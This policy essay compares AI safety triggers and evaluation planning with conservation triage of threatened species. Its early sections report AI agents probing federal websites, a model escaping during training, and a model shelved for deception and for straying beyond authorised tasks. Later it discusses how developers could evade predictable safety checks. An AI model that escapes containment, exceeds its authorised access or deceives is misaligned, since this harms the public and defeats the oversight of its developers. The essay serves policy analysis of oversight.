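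OpenAI was under other pressure at the time. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon dates the start of the wider pause to 25 September, so that pause would have lasted about six days.

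OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The Wall Street Journal had found that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

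| | August pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Tests of hacking ability, and a real attack | Monitoring of a training run | Alignment tests |
| Level | "Critical", which OpenAI defines in words | Any access to the live internet | The company's own standards |
| Action | Halt development at "Critical" | Stop the run; OpenAI chose the wider pause afterwards | Hold back the release |
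| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Deadline | None announced | 30 minutes after the alarm, missed by about two hours | The planned release date |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, longer for some work | Until 1 October | Shelved; a successor came out in November |

The release decision had a natural deadline because staff had the test results before the model was due to be released. Neither company-wide pause had such a deadline, and OpenAI decided after each event how much to stop and for how long. Both times it stopped more than its most specific rules required, but a company with this much freedom could also stop less, and nobody outside could point to a rule it had broken.

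### Knowing what rivals would do

In August, when OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic said it didn't need to. Condon reports that the heads of both companies have called for an industry-wide slowdown, while President Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes". A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage, since its rivals may catch up.

Mengesha thinks that safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and cover too little of how firms, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, these groups would be discussing their response for the first time or guessing at one another's reasoning. He cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. When they didn't know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

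A small example shows why information about rivals matters. Suppose that a firm scores 0 if it carries on, 4 if it and its rival both pause, and −6 if it pauses alone. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability *q*, the expected score from pausing is

4*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 6

so it should pause only if *q* is above 0.6. Two firms that each put *q* at 0.5 will both carry on, although both would prefer to pause together. If each could see that the other had promised to pause in the same circumstances, and believed it, both would stop.

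Mengesha proposes a public registry to provide this information. A government body would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The detailed plans could stay confidential among the participants and the registry. Firms with good plans could get access to public computing power or government contracts, and a firm that failed to act when its own trigger was met could lose a bond it had paid in advance.

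The bond is important because information alone is sometimes not enough to make a firm pause. If a firm would score 7 by carrying on while its rival paused, but 4 if both paused, it would carry on even if it was certain that the rival would stop. Pausing would become the better choice only if the firm lost more than 3 for breaking its promise. In AI, being ahead could be worth billions of dollars, so it might be hard to get any company to pay a large enough bond.

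Published conditions can also make firms less careful. If two companies each have a clause that lets them lower safeguards when the other does, one reckless release frees both. A registry would at least let a regulator find such pairs of clauses before anyone used them. Mengesha's proposal is only a design, and the experiments behind it used climate games, not AI companies. The registry would also cover only those who file, so a foreign rival could remain as unpredictable as before.

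### Triggers that go stale or measure the wrong thing

The main objection to fixed triggers is that the threshold stays the same when conditions change. Kolt and colleagues say that fine-grained rules can't anticipate every contingency in a complex system. In their view, AI laws that don't specify what information would change them are not necessarily defective.

Faster progress can make a trigger stale even if it measures the right thing. Suppose that a company needs new safeguards before its models can do hacking tasks that would take an expert 16 hours. It tests every two months and needs six months to build the safeguards. If the length of task that models can do doubles every *d* months, it should start work when they reach

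16 / 2^((6 + 2)/*d*) hours

If *d* is four months, the trigger is 4 hours. If progress speeds up and *d* falls to two months, the trigger should be 1 hour. A company that kept the 4-hour trigger would start work too late to finish in time.

Some triggers are based on the wrong measurement. A company that watches only for hacking ability may miss a model that deceives its users. GPT-6.1 Astra's problems, for example, appeared in alignment tests. Mengesha wants companies to add outside measures of harm to their technical tests, because current frameworks treat each danger separately. They may therefore miss combinations, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.

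False alarms are another problem. If OpenAI's monitors raised 50 false alarms a day and staff cleared 98% of them in time, the August rule would still stop one run a day unnecessarily. People would soon ask for more than 30 minutes to clear them. Mengesha argues more generally that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up. He also thinks companies have a commercial reason to resist fixed triggers, because they want to stay flexible.

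Conservation managers expect to revise their triggers. The New South Wales guide asks staff to write down why they chose each trigger level and to review the level as evidence comes in. It also recommends at least two measures for each species, so that one can reveal what the other misses. When monitoring data are missing, *Decision triggers are a critical part of evidence-based conservation* (2016) suggests starting from experts' estimates or from a judgment about how much loss is acceptable, and refining the level over time. AI regulators could also start with a rough level, since that would give people something to correct.

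When a company revises its framework matters more than whether it does. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework first and publish the change within 30 days, so a company could loosen a threshold on the day a model reached it. A regulator could instead require companies to publish a looser threshold 60 days before relying on it, along with their reasons and some evidence of what it would have changed in past cases. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately.

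## Choosing what to protect when money and staff are short

Few agencies have enough money and staff to respond to every warning, even when they have agreed how to respond. In 2016 Leah Gerber, a conservation scientist at Arizona State University, compared US spending on endangered species recovery with what the species need. The 1,125 protected species needed $1.21 billion a year and received less than a quarter of that, according to ASU News' *ASU researcher* (2016).

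Agencies were also spreading the money unevenly. Only about 12% of the species received the recommended amount, while some received more than they needed. According to ASU News' *ASU researcher proposes endangered species triage* (2016), Gerber proposed moving the surplus, which she estimated could support the recovery of 180 underfunded species. Her proposal assumes agencies are free to move the money, but a textbook from Open Education Alberta points out that they often aren't.

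Allocating money according to expected gain in this way is called triage, the term doctors use for deciding whom to treat first when there are too many patients.

### Whether anyone can avoid it

In a 2008 paper that both sides of the triage debate still cite, Bottrill and colleagues argued that triage is "simply an unavoidable step" in dividing a limited budget rather than an ethical position. When money can't cover every species, an agency that shares it equally or spends it on the species people like best is still choosing which ones to leave out. Officials made the same kind of choice by never openly deciding whether to give up on the Christmas Island pipistrelle.

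Wilson and Law (2016), in *Ethics of Conservation Triage*, agree that agencies often can't avoid setting priorities, but they think this settles less than Bottrill and colleagues suggest, because scarcity doesn't determine what an agency should aim for. Medical triage is meant to balance three principles: utility (the greatest good for the greatest number), need (the worst-off first) and equality (the same chance of care for everyone). Conservation triage has mostly followed utility alone, which is an ethical position.

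### The Project Prioritization Protocol

The best-known method of conservation triage is the Project Prioritization Protocol, which Liana Joseph, Richard Maloney and Hugh Possingham devised for New Zealand's threatened species. It gives each project a score:

score = *W* × *B* × *S* / *C*

- *W* is the weight, or how much the species matters compared with others.
- *B* is the benefit, which is the species' chance of survival with the project minus its chance without it.
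- *S* is the chance that the project succeeds.
- *C* is the cost.

Suppose an agency has $1 million and three possible projects. The public loves the eagle, so the agency counts it double.

| | Eagle | Frog | Orchid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of survival without the project | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of survival with the project | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the project succeeds | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
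| Cost | $1 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
| Weight × benefit × success | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Score per $1 million | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

The agency should fund the frog and the orchid. Together they cost $0.9 million and have an expected gain of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the eagle even with its double weight.

The other two principles lead to different results. An agency that put need first would choose the eagle, because it has the worst prospects without help. Equal shares would give each species about $333,000, too little to fund any of the three projects.

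The result also depends on how much weight each species gets. If the eagle counted triple, its project would be worth 0.90, more than the other two combined. An agency that worked down the list would still fund the frog project first, because it has the highest score per dollar, and would then have too little left for the eagle. When one project would take most of the budget, comparing whole sets of projects is safer than following the ranking.

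### New Zealand and New South Wales

New Zealand had about 2,000 threatened species and an annual budget of NZ$32 million for them in 2006, according to Cullen's *Prioritising and evaluating biodiversity projects* (2011). The protocol's designers tried it on 32 species, giving more weight to those with few close relatives. The test budget paid for 11 projects with these weights and 16 with equal weights. Ranking species only by how threatened or how valuable they were would have saved fewer species.

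New Zealand's Department of Conservation then consulted 105 experts and ranked its projects in less than 18 months. It has since moved from ranking species to ranking places, which makes sense where one action, such as trapping predators, helps many species at once. The department's *The process for setting priorities* describes software that searches for the group of sites that best covers the country's ecosystems. Since 2017 the ranking has also given extra weight to sites with threatened species, especially those that are unusual or live nowhere else.

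New South Wales, Australia, adopted the protocol for Saving our Species, a programme it launched in 2013. Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues describe the process in *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*. Staff set aside species that roam widely, live mostly in other states, need no immediate help or are too poorly known to plan for. That left 368 species: 312 plants, 47 animals and 9 fungi. In workshops, 262 experts worked out the minimum managers would have to do to give each species a 95% chance of having a viable population in 100 years. The state gave every species the same weight.

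The benefit of helping a species depended mainly on its chance of surviving without help, which nobody could measure. Experts started from a standard figure for each threat category (90% for vulnerable species, 30% for endangered and 5% for critically endangered) and could then revise it. The average benefit was 54 percentage points.

For every action in a project, experts estimated the chances that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would respond. Staff multiplied all these estimates together to get the project's chance of success, which averaged 27%. This method penalises thorough plans. If every estimate is 90%, the calculated chance of success is 73% for a plan with one action and only 21% for a plan with five, even if the extra actions make the species safer.

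The costs ranged from about A$17,000 to A$23 million over 50 years. The next table divides the list into groups, in order of priority.

| Group | Cost of the group per year | Average per species per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 species | A$0.48 million | A$4,800 |
| Next 100 | A$1.34 million | A$13,400 |
| Next 100 | A$3.12 million | A$31,200 |
| Last 68 | A$4.88 million | A$71,800 |

The last 68 species would cost almost as much as the first 300. Most of the cheap projects were for plants, and only three of the 80 projects in the top band were for animals.

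Other lists of environmental projects are even more lopsided. Pannell Discussions' *Selecting environmental projects* describes a set of 7,000 in which the best 5% had an average benefit-cost ratio 330 times the median project's. Some of that gap is probably error, because projects with overestimated benefits tend to rise to the top. Even so, the gap is large enough that ranking projects could help a lot.

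Brazill-Boast and colleagues tested how much the uncertain estimates affected the ranking by running it 10,500 times with slightly different numbers. A project's plausible range covered 60 of the 368 places on average, and 80 for projects in the middle of the ranking. They therefore sorted the projects into five broad bands instead of relying on exact ranks.

### What happened to the species

Two reviews of Saving our Species came out in August 2024. The state environment department's own review, *Saving our Species program review 2016–21* (NSW DCCEEW, 2024), reports that the number of species and ecological communities under effective management rose from 95 in 2016 to 398 in 2021. Staff rated 294 projects and judged 262 to be on track.

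The Audit Office of NSW's *Threatened species and ecological communities* found that the programme managed 364 species and communities in 2022–23, or 31% of those on the state's list. This was down from a peak of 450 in 2018–19. The other 69% received nothing from the programme, not even monitoring, and about 428 of them were high priority.

The auditors also found that the department rated 85% of the species it assessed as on track, but only 34% had a confirmed positive response in their numbers. The others rated on track included species for which staff had done the planned work but not yet seen a result, and some for which they had missed their targets for reducing threats. The coastal emu was rated on track every year from 2019 to 2023, although the department put its population at fewer than 100 in 2015 and fewer than 50 in 2023. The department says a population can take ten years to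 respond, so having few confirmed responses doesn't mean that the programme is failing.

It is also hard to say how much of the increase in managed species was due to the protocol, because the programme's budget rose from A$8 million over its first four years to A$100 million over the next five. The estimated costs may also have been too low. Managing the whole list was estimated to cost A$9.8 million a year, about half the new budget, yet in 2020–21 the programme was managing only 282 species of this kind. The comparison is rough because the budget also paid for wide-ranging species and ecological communities.

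### Letting species go

Many conservationists object that triage makes extinction acceptable. Hayward and Castley (2018), in *Triage in Conservation*, summarise a paper by Buckley, who worries that politicians will take triage to mean some losses are fine. *Conservation Hospice* adds that triage is biased against species that live at low densities, which cost more to protect. The New South Wales ranking, which has three animals in its top band, suggests that ranking by cost can leave out whole kinds of species.

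Supporters of ranking reply that species are lost with or without it. ASU News' *On the topic of strategic prioritization, or 'species triage'* (2017) argues that every decision to fund one species sends the unfunded ones closer to extinction, and that opponents of ranking are hiding this choice. This is a good answer to people who would spend the same money without ranking, but a weaker one to those who think the ranking is wrong about which species are beyond help.

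A species with a low rank may also still get some help. Wilson and Law compare triage to one part of a health system that also offers preventive and palliative care. For a species that managers can't save in the wild, palliative care might mean storing its seed or breeding the last animals in captivity. They also want regular reviews, since conditions and knowledge change.

In 2019, New South Wales staff reviewed the species that seemed to need no immediate help and moved 66 of them into higher-priority groups. Since then, the state has neglected to monitor most of the species left in that category, so some that seemed secure could be lost.

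### Whose budget and whose values

Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter (2017) mainly argue, in *Conservation Triage Falls Short Because Conservation Is Not Like Emergency Medicine*, that conservation budgets aren't fixed. Paramedics at a crash have only the supplies they brought, but a country can decide to spend more on wildlife. Vucetich and his colleagues accept that an individual, a charity or an agency has to work within its budget. But an agency also has a duty to tell the public how much more it needs, and talk of triage may undermine that. Loyal Mehrhoff, who used to run endangered species programmes in Hawaii, makes a similar point in All About Birds' *Who Lives, and Who Dies*: "Prioritization should not have an artificial funding cap."

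New South Wales offers some evidence on whether ranking gives governments an excuse not to spend more. The government greatly increased the budget after the ranking began, which Brazill-Boast and colleagues take as a sign that politicians like the approach. In 2021 it cut the budget by a quarter, to A$75 million over five years. The ranking didn't stop the government from spending more, but it didn't prevent cuts either. After the cut, the department lowered its target for species under effective management from 440 to 230, and in 2022–23 it met its targets for the first time. The lower targets are more worrying than the cut because they made a smaller programme look more successful.

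Vucetich and colleagues also doubt that one number can represent a species' value, because people disagree so deeply about that value. In Alberta, researchers estimated that protecting caribou habitat from oil and forestry would cost more than $100 billion in lost income, while killing wolves would cost tens of millions. The province chose to control wolves and fence in some caribou. Vucetich and colleagues say that most people who know the case doubt caribou can recover without their habitat. They ask whether Albertans lacked the capacity to protect the habitat or valued oil and timber more.

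Vucetich and colleagues' other main case is the red wolf. In 2016 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service moved effort away from the wild population, citing efficiency. It shared no analysis with the public, and they suspect the reason was opposition from landowners and state governments. If so, the agency justified its decision as triage without doing the calculations that triage requires. If it had published a score, the wolf's defenders could have challenged it.

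But scores can hide judgments too. *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* compares two habitats rated on size, condition and surroundings. One is "fair" on all three, and the other is "good" on two and "poor" on one. If "fair" is worth 2.5 points, "poor" 1 and "good" 3.5, the second habitat wins 8 to 7.5. If "good" is worth 3, it loses 7 to 7.5. The choice of scale alone decides the result. The protocol avoids some of this by using probabilities and dollars, but somebody still has to set the weights. Setting them all to one, as New South Wales did, is also a judgment, since it treats a fungus and a parrot as equally important.

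### How AI institutes choose now

Public bodies that test AI models can't check everything either, and their published priorities are mostly lists of risks. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also asked the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of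 control and harmful manipulation.

Legislators also use size to decide which AI developers to regulate most heavily. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds are easy to apply, although the amount of computation used in training is now a less reliable guide to a model's capability than it used to be.

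The closest thing to triage of the tests themselves is the advice from Mougan and colleagues to start with the cheap ones.

The British announcement was unusually open about what the institute would leave out, but a list of risks isn't a ranking. *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* argues that only actions can be priorities, because actions use up money and staff. Testing a particular model's filter for hacking requests is a project with a cost and a chance of success, whereas "cyberattacks" only names a risk, just as a species name only names something to protect. None of these documents compares how much an extra month of work would reduce each risk.

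### Ranking six months of work

Suppose an institute has six months of one evaluator's time and three possible projects. It can use the protocol's formula with the loss from each harm as the weight and staff time in place of cost. The losses are on the same invented scale as in the earlier AI examples.

| | Test for help with biological weapons | Test of a fraud filter | Check on how a developer contains models in testing |
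|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Cut in its probability if the project succeeds | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the project succeeds | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Staff-months | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected loss avoided | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss avoided per staff-month | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |

Each project would avoid an expected loss of 4. The institute can finish both smaller projects in six months and avoid a total expected loss of 8, so the project on the most frightening risk comes last.

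The three questions from New South Wales help estimate the chance of success: whether the developer will give the institute access, whether the test will find the flaw, and whether anyone will fix it. If the probabilities for the biological test are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the chance of success is about 0.4. For an institute that can only advise, the last probability might be 0.2. The chance of success would then be about 0.11, and the test would avoid a loss of only about 1.1. Before hiring more evaluators, such an institute might do better to get the power to make developers act on its findings.

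### Where the formula breaks

The ranking depends heavily on the loss from a biological attack. If that loss is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the biological test is worth as much as the other two projects together. If it is 10,000, the test is worth five times their combined value and should take all the staff. No evidence can settle which number is right, and the cut in probability is just as uncertain. In New South Wales every species had the same weight, so no single species could dominate the ranking.

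Ranges and broad bands don't help here, because the plausible range for the biological test runs from the bottom of the list to the top. An institute would do better to split its staff time first, reserving, say, half for possible catastrophes, and then rank projects only within each half. The split is a value judgment that ministers or legislators should make openly.

AI risks are also linked. A pandemic would hurt the same people the institute had protected from fraud, whereas the extinction of the orange-bellied parrot leaves an orchid elsewhere no worse off. Projects overlap too. If two tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, so the second test adds only 16 percentage points. If they miss the same models, it adds nothing. The formula counts the full 80% for each test in both cases. It can also undervalue a safeguard that reduces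 several risks at once, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. New South Wales had a small version of this problem and split the cost when two species needed the same action in the same place.

Both fields have to guess a project's chance of success, but conservation managers' guesses are better informed. The experts in New South Wales could draw on years of poisoning foxes and clearing weeds, and the ranking still changed a lot. AI evaluators have a much shorter record, and it may not apply to the next model. An institute could at least write down its estimate before each project and compare it with the result. Brazill-Boast and colleagues hope to replace experts' opinions with data in this way.

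The biggest difference is that weeds don't respond to what an agency monitors, but a developer that knows which safeguards the institute will check may put less work into the others. Suppose the institute can check three safeguards out of ten at each release. If it always checks the same three, the developer has no reason to fear a check on the other seven. If it picks three at random, each has a 30% chance of being checked, and fixing a weak safeguard saves the developer money on average when the penalty for being caught is more than about 3.3 times the cost of the fix. The institute could check the safeguards against the worst harms more often. With a 60% chance of a check, the penalty need only be more than about 1.7 times the cost of the fix.

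*Setting conservation priorities in multi-actor systems* (2023) argues that current ranking methods can't find the best decision because they ignore what other organizations will do. An institute that tests a model for hacking ability adds little if the developer and two other governments already do this well. Institutes could divide the work if they trust one another's results.

The objection that budgets aren't fixed is stronger for AI than for wildlife, because AI developers can afford to help pay for their own oversight. Drug companies in the United States have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and a government could charge AI developers in a similar way. Evaluators who depended on those fees might become reluctant to upset the companies, so the fee should be the same whatever the result.

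An AI institute can also show the public what it leaves undone when money and staff are short. It took an audit to reveal that New South Wales was leaving 428 high-priority species and communities without funding. An AI institute could publish its own list each year of the checks it skipped and the staff it would have needed to do them. It should publish the list only after the releases in question, because developers could otherwise learn in advance which checks it would skip.
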